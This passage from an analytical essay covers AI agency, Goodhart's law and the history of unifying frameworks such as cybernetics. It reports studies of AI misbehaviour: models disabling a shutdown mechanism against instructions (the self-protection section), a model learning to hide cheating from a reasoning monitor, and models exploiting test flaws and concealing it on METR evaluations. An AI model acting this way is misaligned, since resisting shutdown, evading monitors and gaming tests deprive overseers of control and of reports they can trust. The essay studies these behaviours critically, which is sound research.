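The more capable models fitted this picture better. They chose more decisively, and the value they gave a gamble was closer to the average value of its possible results. In the largest models, preferences formed cycles less than 1% of the time. Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. By one calculation, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives.

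The models' answers became more consistent as capability increased, which supports Yudkowsky's prediction because they could have become less consistent. But answering a questionnaire consistently is very different from dividing limited resources between plans. The questionnaire also forced a model with no view on an exchange between lives to pick an option, and fitting utilities to those choices turns slight leanings into an exchange rate.

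Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that the cultural values models express vary greatly with the question's format. Wording affects longer work too. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which the language model GLM-5.2 repeatedly analyzed the same medical evidence and reported whether an exposure was harmful. When the experimenters called the exposure a vaccine, the model concluded that it was harmful in 12% of runs. The rate rose to 28% when they specified which effect to estimate, and to 46% when they also explained which measurements came after the exposure. The experiment measured conclusions rather than preferences, but anyone who infers preferences from a model's choices has to allow for shifts of this size.

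Both kinds of finding can be true, because a model may answer consistently within each of two formats but differently between them. Mazeika's utilities would then predict the model's choices between new pairs of outcomes in the same questionnaire, much as we can predict that a new piece of jade will be tough. They would be a poor guide to what the model does when it manages someone's budget.

### Do they pursue the goals people give them?

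Tom Everitt and colleagues measured the goal-directedness of language models in 2025, meaning how fully the models use their abilities for a goal. In one kind of task, which involves measuring blocks and building with them, the researchers tested each part of the task separately, estimated how well the model would do if it used all its skill, and compared that with what it did. If random choices would score 20, full use of its ability would score 80, and the model scores 65, it has gained 45 of a possible 60 points over random choice, or 75%. Most models were not fully goal-directed by this measure. A model's level was fairly similar across tasks, and encouraging or discouraging prompts changed it only moderately, which suggests a stable property that is different from skill.

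A model can also drift from its goal during a long task. Rauno Arike and colleagues gave models a goal, exposed them to competing pressures, and found that every model drifted to some degree. The best system, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added instructions and tools, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that people should stop treating agents built on language models as normal agents. The underlying models keep no record between exchanges, and they choose words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. Small changes in wording can change their behavior a lot. They also deal with the world only through text, which may omit something. Perrier and Bennett say these features make it hard to tell one such agent from another, or to establish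 that the agent in today's session is the same one as in yesterday's. Developers can add yesterday's text to today's, but then the apparent continuity depends on who selects and summarizes that text.

The claim that these systems struggle to satisfy any definition of agency goes too far. Orseau's definition allows an agent to take some wrong steps at random, and it can be applied to a single path. A program that spends an hour repairing code, and tries a new approach whenever a test fails, would meet it. People are sensitive to wording too. The objection is much stronger against predictions that extend across sessions. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) describes a design that asks each question in a new session, with no memory of the others. Whatever stays constant across those sessions belongs to the model's parameters, and a plan made in one session can't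 affect the next unless something saves it.

### Predicting self-protection

The term "agent" supports modest predictions well. If a system has reached the same result from many starting points, and has changed its methods when they stopped working, you can expect it to get around a similar new obstacle. For example, a coding system that has repeatedly worked around missing software will probably work around one more missing package. The observer has to identify the goal from earlier cases, and the prediction no longer holds if rewording the task changes that goal.

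An agent can act to protect itself only if staying on helps it reach its goal, it represents that fact, and it has some action that affects whether it stays on. Deep Blue was an agent by Dennett's standard and couldn't win a game with the power off, but it could only make chess moves. The definitions of Dennett, Orseau and Kenton don't settle whether a system meets these conditions, but someone can often check, for instance by listing the commands the system can run.

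In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave language models simple tasks and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. The models could run commands, including ones that disabled the shutdown. Some disabled it, in as many as 97% of runs in one condition, and sometimes despite explicit instructions to allow it. The rate depended heavily on how clear those instructions were and where they appeared in the prompt. A system whose main goal was to keep running should have been less sensitive to the wording, so the results fit at least as well with a system whose goal was to finish its task. The two explanations predict different behavior once the task is complete, so an experimenter could compare them by announcing the shutdown after the last step.

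## Goodhart's law in institutions and machine learning

Some predictions about AI, such as those based on Goodhart's law, don't depend on whether a system is an agent. Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure stops tracking what it measured once people use it as a target. Writers apply it to school tests, government statistics and the scores that developers use to train AI systems.

In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, who feared an outbreak of plague, paid a reward for every dead rat. People delivered so many corpses that the officials switched to paying one cent per tail. Soon live rats without tails appeared in the city, perhaps because catchers had spared them to breed, and some residents were farming rats for the reward. When the officials ended the program, people released the now worthless rats and the population surged. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*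 (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) opens with this case. The goal was fewer rats, and the number of tails was the proxy, the quantity measured in place of the goal.

### From monetary policy to university audits

British officials found that the amount of money people held had a fairly steady relation to incomes and interest rates, and they hoped to use it to steer the economy. The relation broke down in the early 1970s, soon after the Bank of England changed its rules on lending. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank, concluded in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when policymakers use it to try to control something.

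The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social statistics in the same decade. He argued that the more officials base decisions on a number, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it was supposed to monitor. If a government funds schools by their test scores, for example, teachers may drill pupils on test questions, which makes the scores less informative and the lessons worse.

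In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticized his colleagues for using people's behavior under old policies to predict the effects of new ones. Firms might hire more workers when prices rise unexpectedly. But if a government keeps inflation high to create jobs, firms and workers will come to expect it, and the effect will fade. Lucas's critique covers any change of policy, whether or not anyone sets a numerical target. It applies only to people, or other things that can form expectations, and not to the weather, so relying on a weather model doesn't make it less accurate.

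The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording in 1997, in a critique of audits at British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart had described a tendency in economic policy, but Strathern's sentence covers every measure without exception. Taken literally, it is false. A sprinter can spend years trying to lower her time for 100 meters, and that time remains a good measure because her goal is to run 100 meters quickly.

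### Four ways for a measure to fail

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms that people had been calling Goodhart's law. Garrabrant illustrated them with basketball, where height is a decent proxy for ability.

A coach who picks the tallest of 1,000 applicants will probably not get the best player, because height is only part of what makes a player good. Taller picks are still better on average, but by less than the difference in height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant called this regressional Goodhart, and it amounts to selecting partly on noise.

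The relation between height and ability also may not hold at extreme heights. The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, was 2.72 meters tall because of a disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. A coach whose records covered only players between 1.8 and 2.1 meters tall could not have learned this from them.

In the third mechanism, causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. A coach who gives his players thicker soles raises their measured height without changing their ability.

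Finally, applicants who learn that the coach selects by height may lie about how tall they are. This is adversarial Goodhart, the only one of the four that needs a strategic opponent who knows about the measure and whose goals differ from the coach's.

Gradient descent changes parameters in whatever direction improves the score. It has no representation of the trainers and no aims that conflict with theirs, so it is not an opponent of this kind. Suppose people who rate a chatbot's answers prefer confident ones, since confident people are often right. Training will then make the answers more confident, including the wrong ones. This may look like bluffing to a user, but the mechanism is the same as with the thick soles.

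A trained model, however, may pose a problem like that of the lying applicants if it can work out how a program will score its answers and choose them accordingly. (Turner's question about reward was whether such a model wants the score for its own sake.) So even if trainers face no opponent during training, they may face one afterwards.

### Errors that selection can live with

The noise case has simple mathematics. Write

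M = G + ξ

where M is a candidate's score on the proxy, G is how well it meets the goal, and ξ is the error. Suppose G and ξ are independent and both are standard normal, which means that they follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then

E(G | M = m) = m/2

The expected goal value is half the proxy score, because the goal and the error vary equally and so, on average, each accounts for half of any score. Candidates who score 4 have an average goal value of 2, which will disappoint anyone who expected 4. Selecting harder still always helps, since the expected goal value rises with the score, from 1.5 at a score of 3 to 2 at a score of 4.

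The score becomes less useful for telling the best candidates apart. Its correlation with the goal is 0.71 among all candidates, but only about 0.23 among those who score above 5, roughly one in 4,900. Those high scorers still have an average goal value of about 2.7. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case, in which the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero while the goal keeps rising. Under Strathern's wording this would be a failure, even though the coach still gets strong candidates.

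Selection can go wrong if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extremely large errors are much more common than under a bell curve. The table compares two graders. One has the standard normal errors described above. The other scores answers perfectly, except that a fault adds between 100 and 1,000 points to one answer in 10,000 at random. The fault is a crude substitute for a heavy tail, but it has the same effect over the range in the table. In both cases, answer quality is standard normal, and someone keeps the answer with the highest score.

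| Number of answers to choose from | Average quality of the chosen answer, normal errors | Average quality of the chosen answer, rare large fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.42 |
| 100,000 | 3.10 | 0.00 |

With 100,000 answers, the fault has almost certainly affected some of them, and the winner is whichever got the largest bonus. It is no better than an answer picked at random. In 2024 researchers proved the general version. If the goal has a light tail and an independent error has a heavy enough one, the selected candidates' average value on the goal falls back toward the population average as the required score rises. If the goal has the heavier tail, selection keeps finding better candidates, because an extreme score then usually comes from an extremely good candidate.

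An engineer who compared the two graders on up to 1,000 answers would prefer the faulty one and have less than a 10% chance of seeing the fault. As with financial crashes, the largest error seen so far may be a poor guide to the largest possible error.

### When the error depends on the goal

Earlier theorems assumed that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped that assumption. For normal variables, they found that the average goal of candidates who score above a high threshold m is approximately

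E(G | M > m) ≈ m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error, and c is the covariance between them. Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.25. Each extra point on the proxy then brings 0.8 points of the goal if the two are independent. It brings about 0.68 if c is 0.4, because a high score then owes more to the error. If c is −0.4, it brings about 1.33, because a candidate whose error pulls the score down needs an even higher goal value to reach the threshold.

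The case is benign for every possible c if the goal varies more than the error. If the error varies more, c can be negative enough that selection lowers the goal. But then the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated, and a simple check on a few hundred candidates would reveal this before anyone used the proxy as a target.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other, more worrying example, the goal can't be negative, averages 1 and rarely takes large values. The error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest for candidates with the least of the goal. Headlines might work like this if the articles with the least to report had the most sensational ones. In the example, selection on the proxy drives the goal toward zero, its lowest possible value. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the strong Goodhart's law.

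They also report, surprisingly, that the goal collapses faster when the error has a lighter tail, the reverse of what happens when error and goal are independent. Large errors of size x occur with a frequency proportional to 1/x^b, where b now stands for the shape of the tail and a larger b means a lighter tail. With the smallest possible error set to 1, candidates who score above 100 have an average goal of about one ten-thousandth if b is 3 and about one millionth if b is 4.

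That comparison holds the score fixed, but about one candidate in 10,000 scores above 100 if b is 3, and only about one in a million does with the lighter tail, where b is 4. In this example, the average goal value of the selected candidates roughly equals the fraction selected, whatever b is. Keeping the top one in a million therefore gives about the same poor result with either tail, and the harm comes from the dependence between error and goal.

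These theorems apply to a real system only if it meets their conditions, which is the last of the four checks. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how often real proxies have heavy tails.

### Overoptimized language models

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate an answer. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured what happens when training relies too heavily on a reward model. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and called its ratings the gold score. They trained other reward models, mostly much smaller, to imitate it, and then optimized a language model's answers against the imitations. The imitations' ratings, called the proxy score, kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

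In the simplest method, a program generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then fitted the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's original ones (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence), and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would come when the program kept the best of about 150 answers, and the gain would be gone at the best of about 24 million.

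Independent normal errors would never have produced the fall, so the reward models must have made larger or more systematic errors. The experiment's main weakness is that the gold score also came from a network, so the exact curves may not hold for human raters.

A safety check can fail in the same way once it becomes a training target. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor the reasoning that another model wrote out before it acted. The monitor caught many attempts to cheat on programming tasks. When the researchers also penalized the model being monitored for reasoning that the monitor flagged, it eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

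### A test result with three values

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered a version of this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

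METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited flaws in the test software, obtained answers it wasn't meant to see and tried to conceal what it had done. The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored those runs.

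| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours |

None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs removed the data for several of the longest tasks, and Research & Development World reports a resulting confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the figures robust. Even the lowest may be too high, because cheating that METR missed still counts as success.

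METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. This requirement would be a stronger reason for doubt if the published result had made the model look good.

The cheating shows that a score can stop measuring what it was meant to measure even when the tester never uses it for training. Giving the model a score to reach in each run was enough. The cheating doesn't by itself show that training on scores taught the model to cheat, though that is an obvious suspicion. METR could also read the model's unedited reasoning, which presumably helped it detect cheating. Baker's experiment suggests that reading the reasoning would become a less reliable way to detect cheating if developers trained models to keep suspicious remarks out of it.

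### Does optimization need a limit?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that no trained model exactly satisfies its objective, because the network can't represent every function, the training data are a finite sample, and training stops short of the best solution. The objective also never captures exactly what the developers intended. Under strong enough optimization, these gaps can turn into the strong form of Goodhart's law, and nobody can tell in advance where that will happen. Since a capable system might resist correction, the paper concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on how far they optimize.

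The gaps are real, since even good image classifiers make mistakes. But Maier and colleagues treat the strong form as the plausible default, which the theorems don't establish. The theorems imply that some errors are benign, others erase the gains, and harm arises where error and goal depend on each other in a particular way. One of the three reasons even counts against the strong form, because a training run that stops short of the best solution also stops short of the extreme scores at which a proxy is most likely to fail.

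The claim about the breaking point is stronger, because Gao and colleagues could locate the peak only by consulting the gold score, which real developers don't have. But developers can ask people to rate samples during training and stop when the ratings drop. If people can judge the answers, this would catch a decline soon after it started, which is good enough if a short overshoot does no lasting damage. So the case for a limit fixed in advance is strongest when neither condition holds, for instance if a model writes security software that its users can't evaluate.

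### One mechanism for brains, markets and peacocks?

John and colleagues claim that a single mechanism, proxy failure, explains the Hanoi rats, Campbell's schools, addiction and the peacock's tail. In their account, a regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy for it. An agent is anything the regulator rewards or selects, even if it is passive. In addiction, the regulator is the brain system that ranks possible actions, the agents are the brain's competing representations of those actions, and the proxy is a dopamine signal. The signal normally reflects how valuable an action is. A drug raises it directly, so the brain strengthens the habit of taking the drug, even though no part of the brain need intend this.

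There is pressure toward failure when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy without serving the goal. Other pressures can counteract this one, because a peacock whose tail grows too large dies and a company whose staff chase useless targets for too long goes bankrupt.

In one of the 20 commentaries that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed with the article, the ecologist Peter Nonacs denied that the peacock's tail is a proxy failure. He argued that a peahen who chose a healthy but drab mate would have sons that few females wanted, so if her goal is to have many grandchildren, the bright tail is an accurate proxy. John and colleagues replied that his perspective was valid but that no single goal is the correct one, and that proxy failure exists only relative to a choice of regulator, goal and agent. For example, a population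 of peafowl that put fewer resources into tails might be better off as a whole, even though each peahen chose well.

This reply defends the examples but makes the theory harder to test. If an observer may choose the goal after seeing the outcome, almost any process can be described as containing a proxy failure or as containing none. The theory can make a testable prediction only if somebody fixes the goal beforehand, as the officials in Hanoi did. A proxy that stays accurate doesn't refute the theory either, since some constraint may have limited the pressure on it. John and colleagues do make one testable claim, that more complex systems are more prone to proxy failure, but they acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested it.

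Jonathan Bartlett objected that natural selection and deliberate choice are too different to share a mechanism. A person can choose a step because of where it will lead, while natural selection favors only what works now. John and colleagues replied that they claimed only a functional equivalence. The difference matters for predicting how long a failure will last. Officials who foresee that a bounty on rat tails will lead people to farm rats can decide not to offer it, but natural selection cannot anticipate that a proxy will fail.

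Jakob Kapeller and colleagues raised another objection, pointing out that a proxy can fail without anyone optimizing it. John and colleagues improved the theory in response by distinguishing open failure, in which the proxy was poor to begin with, from closed failure, in which optimization made it worse. The two kinds of failure can need opposite remedies. John and colleagues thought that a hiring quota that helps few people because few employers use it might need wider use, while paying more per rat tail would have produced more rat farms.

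Mihnea Moldoveanu, who studies management, attributed such failures to the agents' superior skill. For example, a saleswoman might earn 10% on her first $1 million of sales in a quarter, 15% on the second and 20% on the rest. If she sells $4 million in a year, she earns $400,000 by spreading the sales evenly across the quarters and $650,000 by closing every deal in one quarter. John and colleagues agreed that such cases are common, but replied that failure doesn't require clever agents. The faulty grader is a good example, since no clever agent is involved.

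### A family of mechanisms

These cases share little more than the fact that something selects on M while somebody cares about G. This isn't enough to predict whether the goal will keep rising, level off or collapse, because that depends on the error and on who can influence it. The remedies also differ. Testing the best candidates a second time corrects for noise, but a player with thick soles will measure just as tall the second time. Keeping the measure secret stops applicants from lying about their height, but it doesn't solve the problem with Wadlow's legs. "Goodhart's law" is therefore better understood as a name for several mechanisms than as one law, and a forecast about AI has to specify which of them it relies on.

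The statistical mechanisms behind Goodhart's law apply to AI systems whether or not those systems resemble institutions. If the errors in a score are independent of the goal and vary as much as the goal does, the expected value of the goal is half the score, for job applicants and chatbot answers alike. Developers can examine a reward model's errors by having people rate a sample of the answers it scores highest.

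Some advice about gaming also carries over, though less reliably. The biologist David Haig suggested in his commentary that people may strive harder for excellence when they don't know how others will judge their work. METR's tests of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fit this pattern. In June 2025 METR reported that o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, where it could see the whole scoring program, and in under 1% of its attempts at a broader set, where it generally couldn't. The two sets differed in other ways too, so the visible scoring program may not explain the whole gap.

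Several commentators also recommended relying on people's existing motives. Doctors want to diagnose heart attacks correctly, so a hospital can give them a three-question checklist without expecting them to game it. Developers can't assume that a model has a similar motive, because whatever dispositions it has come from the same kind of training whose scores they worry it will game.

A measure's good record in an institution can also be falsely reassuring, because institutions search for ways to score well much less thoroughly than training does. A school might use the same marking scheme for decades, with a few hundred essays a year, and never see an essay get top marks it doesn't deserve. A developer who turns the scheme into a reward model and generates millions of essays against it may find one in an afternoon, and training will then produce more like it.

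## The record of unifying frameworks since cybernetics

Scientists proposed frameworks at least as broad as "optimization" long before anyone grouped evolution with AI training. Many made predictions outside their original fields, and these predictions are the most useful part of the record because a framework nearly always fits the cases that inspired it.

### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project was not a success, but that it led Wiener to think of purposeful behavior as closing the gap between the present state and a goal. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behavior purposeful if an observer can interpret it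 as directed toward a final condition, in which the moving thing reaches a definite relation in time or space to another object or event. They thought all such behavior needs negative feedback, in which signals from the goal restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot it.

Wiener later named the field cybernetics. Its general claim was that animals and machines that pursue goals have the same structure. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an early statement of the theory, describes this structure as signals traveling in a closed path and treats the energy as irrelevant.

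Rosenblueth, a physiologist, gave the team a medical prediction. People with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, may reach for a glass smoothly at first and then shake more and more as the hand gets close. Machines with badly adjusted feedback do something similar. Suppose your shower is 6 degrees too hot, and you always turn the tap just enough to cancel the error you feel. If you feel the temperature at once, one turn is enough. If you feel it one turn late, the errors run 6, 6, 0, −6, −6, 0, 6 and keep repeating. Correcting only half the error you feel each time makes the swings die out.

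"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) suggested that the cerebellum mainly controls feedback in purposeful movement. This claim has held up fairly well. Neurologists still think the cerebellum coordinates movement, and delayed feedback is still a standard explanation of the tremor that cerebellar damage causes. But many researchers now think the cerebellum also predicts the result of a movement before any signal comes back, which goes beyond feedback.

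The general definition of purpose did worse. Taylor attacked it in 1950 in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. A clock that happens to run down at midnight on New Year's Eve reaches a final condition that coincides with another event, so the definition seems to give the clock a purpose. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* with the example of a car following a man down a road, clearly in order to run him over. They saw no important difference in the analysis if machinery were steering instead of a driver. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks only minds can have purposes, but it doesn't show that the definition excludes the clock.

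The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised another difficulty in 1959. A cat may crouch in front of a mousehole that has no mouse in it. The cat has a purpose even though it can't be receiving signals from a mouse.

Cybernetics flourished into the 1960s. Engineers and biologists kept the mathematics of feedback, and mostly stopped looking for one definition of purpose.

### The good regulator theorem

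Roger Conant, an engineer, and W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* in 1970. They claimed to have proved the statement in the title for anything that controls anything else. They concluded that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment, and they hoped this would give neurology a theoretical foundation.

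A greenhouse illustrates the proof. Days are cold, mild or hot, and the gardener wants the same temperature inside every day. On hot days she can open a window or run a fan, with the same result. If she sometimes turned the heater on instead, the temperature would vary more, so she would be regulating it less well. If she tossed a coin to choose between the window and the fan, she would do equally well, but her method would be needlessly complicated. The simplest of the best regulators therefore has one action for each kind of day. Conant and Ashby call a regulator a model of the system if its actions depend on the system's state in this way.

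The theorem is much weaker than the paper's title. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some regulators that aren't models do just as well, though they called these "unnecessarily complex". They also measured success by how little the outcome varies. By that measure, a gardener who heated the greenhouse to 60°C every day and killed all the plants would be a perfect regulator. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof assumes the regulator knows the exact state of the system, and that even a regulator that just copies its input counts as a model.

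Wentworth proved a version of the good regulator theorem that uses a stronger sense of "model". Suppose you read a long weather report in the morning and can keep only a short note. In the afternoon someone offers you a bet on rain, at odds you don't know in advance. If the bet is worth taking only when the chance of rain is above 35%, you should refuse it at 30% and accept it at 40%. Any two different probabilities call for different choices on some bet, so the shortest note that always lets you choose correctly records the probability of rain and nothing else. The result requires that decisions are the best possible, that information arrives in stages, that there is a reason to store as little of it as possible, and that later information can pose many different problems. Richens's theorem about general agents recovers a model from their choices in a similar way.

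Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repaired the theorem in the opposite direction. They proved that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates as signals arrive. These beliefs are the regulator's model, which can be substantial, like that of a detective who eliminates suspects, or trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer can attribute to it only one unchanging belief, that the door and its surroundings are in one of the acceptable states.

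Wentworth's substantive conclusion therefore applies to few regulators, while Virgo's version covers many because its conclusion is nearly empty. Neither shows that brains must have models, though some brains do. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in rats' brains that fire when the animal is in a particular place. Other creatures may manage without models. A small vehicle will steer toward a lamp if each of its two light sensors drives the wheel on the opposite side, even though nothing in the vehicle represents where the lamp is.

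People still cite the good regulator theorem for more than it establishes. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* counts over 1,700 citations of it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) notes that some people use the theorem to argue that machines are conscious, and rejects the inference because it would also make a thermostat conscious. But the paper still accepts that regulation requires an internal model. Conant and Ashby proved this only for the simplest regulators and in a thin sense of "model".

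### General systems theory

The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy thought there were laws for systems in general, whatever they consist of, because the same equations keep turning up in different sciences. One of his examples was the logistic equation,

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

in which a quantity N grows at a rate r at first and then levels off at a limit K. He pointed out that it describes certain chemical reactions as well as human populations with limited resources.

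In 1920, Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted the logistic curve to the population of the United States and put its limit at about 197 million. Their curve gives about 149 million for 1950, when the census counted 151 million, and about 190 million for 2020, when it counted 331 million. The equation assumes that the growth rate r and the limit K stay fixed. Thirty years of good predictions had not shown that they would, and birth rates, immigration and farming all changed.

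In 1956 the economist Kenneth Boulding, a founder of general systems theory, warned that "all we can say about practically everything is almost nothing". Few researchers now look for laws that apply to systems in general, but biologists still use a narrower result, Bertalanffy's equation for how animals grow. For a fish species with a maximum length of 100 cm and a growth coefficient of 0.2 per year, the equation gives a length of about 63 cm at age five. Fisheries use such estimates to decide how many fish to catch.

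### Catastrophe theory

The French mathematician René Thom studied systems that change suddenly when conditions change smoothly. He showed that if such a system always settles at a low point of some smooth function, and no more than four conditions control that function, the jumps have only seven basic shapes, apart from exceptional cases.

Christopher Zeeman, a British mathematician, applied the theory to heartbeats, prison riots, stock market crashes and dogs. In the shape he used most often, the system rests where

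x³ − ax − b = 0

For a dog, x measures behavior from retreat (negative) to attack (positive), b measures how far rage exceeds fear, and a is larger when the dog feels a lot of both. When a is 3, the dog keeps retreating as b rises until b reaches 2, and then x jumps from −1 to 2 and the dog attacks. If b falls again, the dog keeps attacking until b reaches −2.

In 1977 Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann published a critique of such applications in *Nature*. They objected that the variables were often vague, that nobody had justified the mathematical assumptions for the systems in question, and that the predictions tended to be trivial, untestable or false. In the dog example, Thom's theorem determines the shape only near one point, and only up to a smooth stretching of the axes. Without an independent scale for rage, "b reaches 2" means only that the dog gets angry enough to attack. Nobody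 had shown that a dog's behavior settles at the low point of a function, either.

Catastrophe theory never regained its popularity as a general program, but its mathematics is sound, and it works where another science supplies the smooth function its central theorem requires. In optics that function is travel time, because light takes paths along which travel time is stationary, meaning that tiny changes to the path hardly affect it. Michael Berry and John Nye used the theory in the 1970s to explain the patterns that form where rays bunch together, such as the bright, pointed curve at the bottom of a sunlit coffee cup.

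### Sandpiles and networks

A fluid reaches its critical point only if someone sets the temperature. In 1987 Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld described a model that reaches a critical state by itself. A program drops grains one at a time onto a grid. Any square with four grains topples and passes one to each neighbor, which may then topple too, and grains fall off at the edges. Eventually avalanches come in all sizes, and their frequency falls roughly as a power of their size. Bak believed that this "self-organized criticality" also explains earthquakes, extinctions and market crashes.

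Real sand did not behave like the model. In 1989 Heinrich Jaeger and colleagues found that sand in a slowly turning drum slipped in large avalanches of similar size at fairly regular intervals. Moving grains have momentum, which the model leaves out, so a slide doesn't stop as soon as the slope is stable again. In 1996 a group in Oslo tried rice. Long grains, which friction stops quickly, gave avalanches close to the model's prediction, but rounder grains did not.

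Bak's model also implies that a mass extinction needs no special cause if species depend on one another as the squares of the grid do. Some extinction data fit a power law. But in 1996 the physicist Mark Newman produced a power law from a model in which outside shocks cause every extinction, so a power law is consistent with both explanations. There is good evidence that an asteroid caused the extinction that ended the dinosaurs. Mathematicians still actively study Bak's model, and neuroscientists have used it since 2003 to study bursts of activity in brain tissue, where its relevance is still disputed.

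Power laws also inspired the theory of scale-free networks. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed that many networks grow by adding members, and that new members are more likely to link to those that already have many links. The share of members with k links then falls as k^(−γ), where γ is usually between 2 and 3. If γ is 2.5, members with 100 times as many links are 100,000 times rarer. In 2000 they and Hawoong Jeong predicted that networks of this kind, including the internet, would survive random failures but break apart if the few best-connected members were attacked.

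In 2005, John Doyle and colleagues examined the internet's physical wiring and found that its hubs, the routers with the most connections, sit at the edge of the network, serving local customers, rather than in the core. A router can handle many slow connections or a few fast ones, and those in the core have a few fast ones. Destroying the hubs would cut off their local customers but leave the rest of the network connected. Two networks can therefore have the same number of links per member and fail in very different ways.

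In 2019 Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset tested the more basic claim that scale-free networks are common. They examined 928 networks, including social, biological and technological ones. Only 4% met their strictest criteria, and a log-normal distribution fitted most of the networks at least as well as a power law. Ivan Voitalov and colleagues replied that the distribution of links in a real network need only approach a power law as the number of links gets large, and that scale-free networks are not rare by this standard. Their definition is reasonable, since fluids also follow their power law only near the critical point, but it is harder to test because few members of any network have very many links. Under either definition, the internet shows that being scale-free doesn't determine how a network will break.

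### Complex adaptive systems

The Santa Fe Institute, which opened in New Mexico in 1984, brought together physicists, biologists and economists to study "complex adaptive systems". These systems, such as economies, immune systems and rainforests, have many parts that respond to one another and change with experience. Researchers there hoped to find principles common to all of them.

In 1969 Stuart Kauffman, later a leading figure at the institute, predicted how the number of cell types in an organism depends on its number of genes. He imagined a network in which each gene is either on or off and follows a random rule that depends on two others. Such a network eventually repeats a cycle of states. Kauffman identified each possible cycle with a type of cell and found in simulations that the number of cycles grew roughly as the square root of the number of genes. Biologists long thought that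 humans had about 100,000 genes, which would give about 316 cell types, close to the 250 or so in textbooks.

Later findings undermined both sides of the match. Humans turned out to have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which gives only about 140 cell types. In 2003 Björn Samuelsson and Carl Troein proved that the number of cycles grows faster than any fixed power of the number of genes, and that early simulations had missed most of the cycles.

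Another idea was that adaptation drives systems to "the edge of chaos", between rigid order and randomness. In 1988 Norman Packard evolved simple programs to solve a problem and reported that the successful ones gathered near that edge. Melanie Mitchell, Peter Hraber and James Crutchfield repeated the experiment in 1993 and did not get the same result. Mitchell and Crutchfield worked at Santa Fe, so the test came from within the field. The institute is still active, and researchers still simulate many interacting individuals, for example to study epidemics, without assuming that all complex systems obey the same laws.

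### The free energy principle

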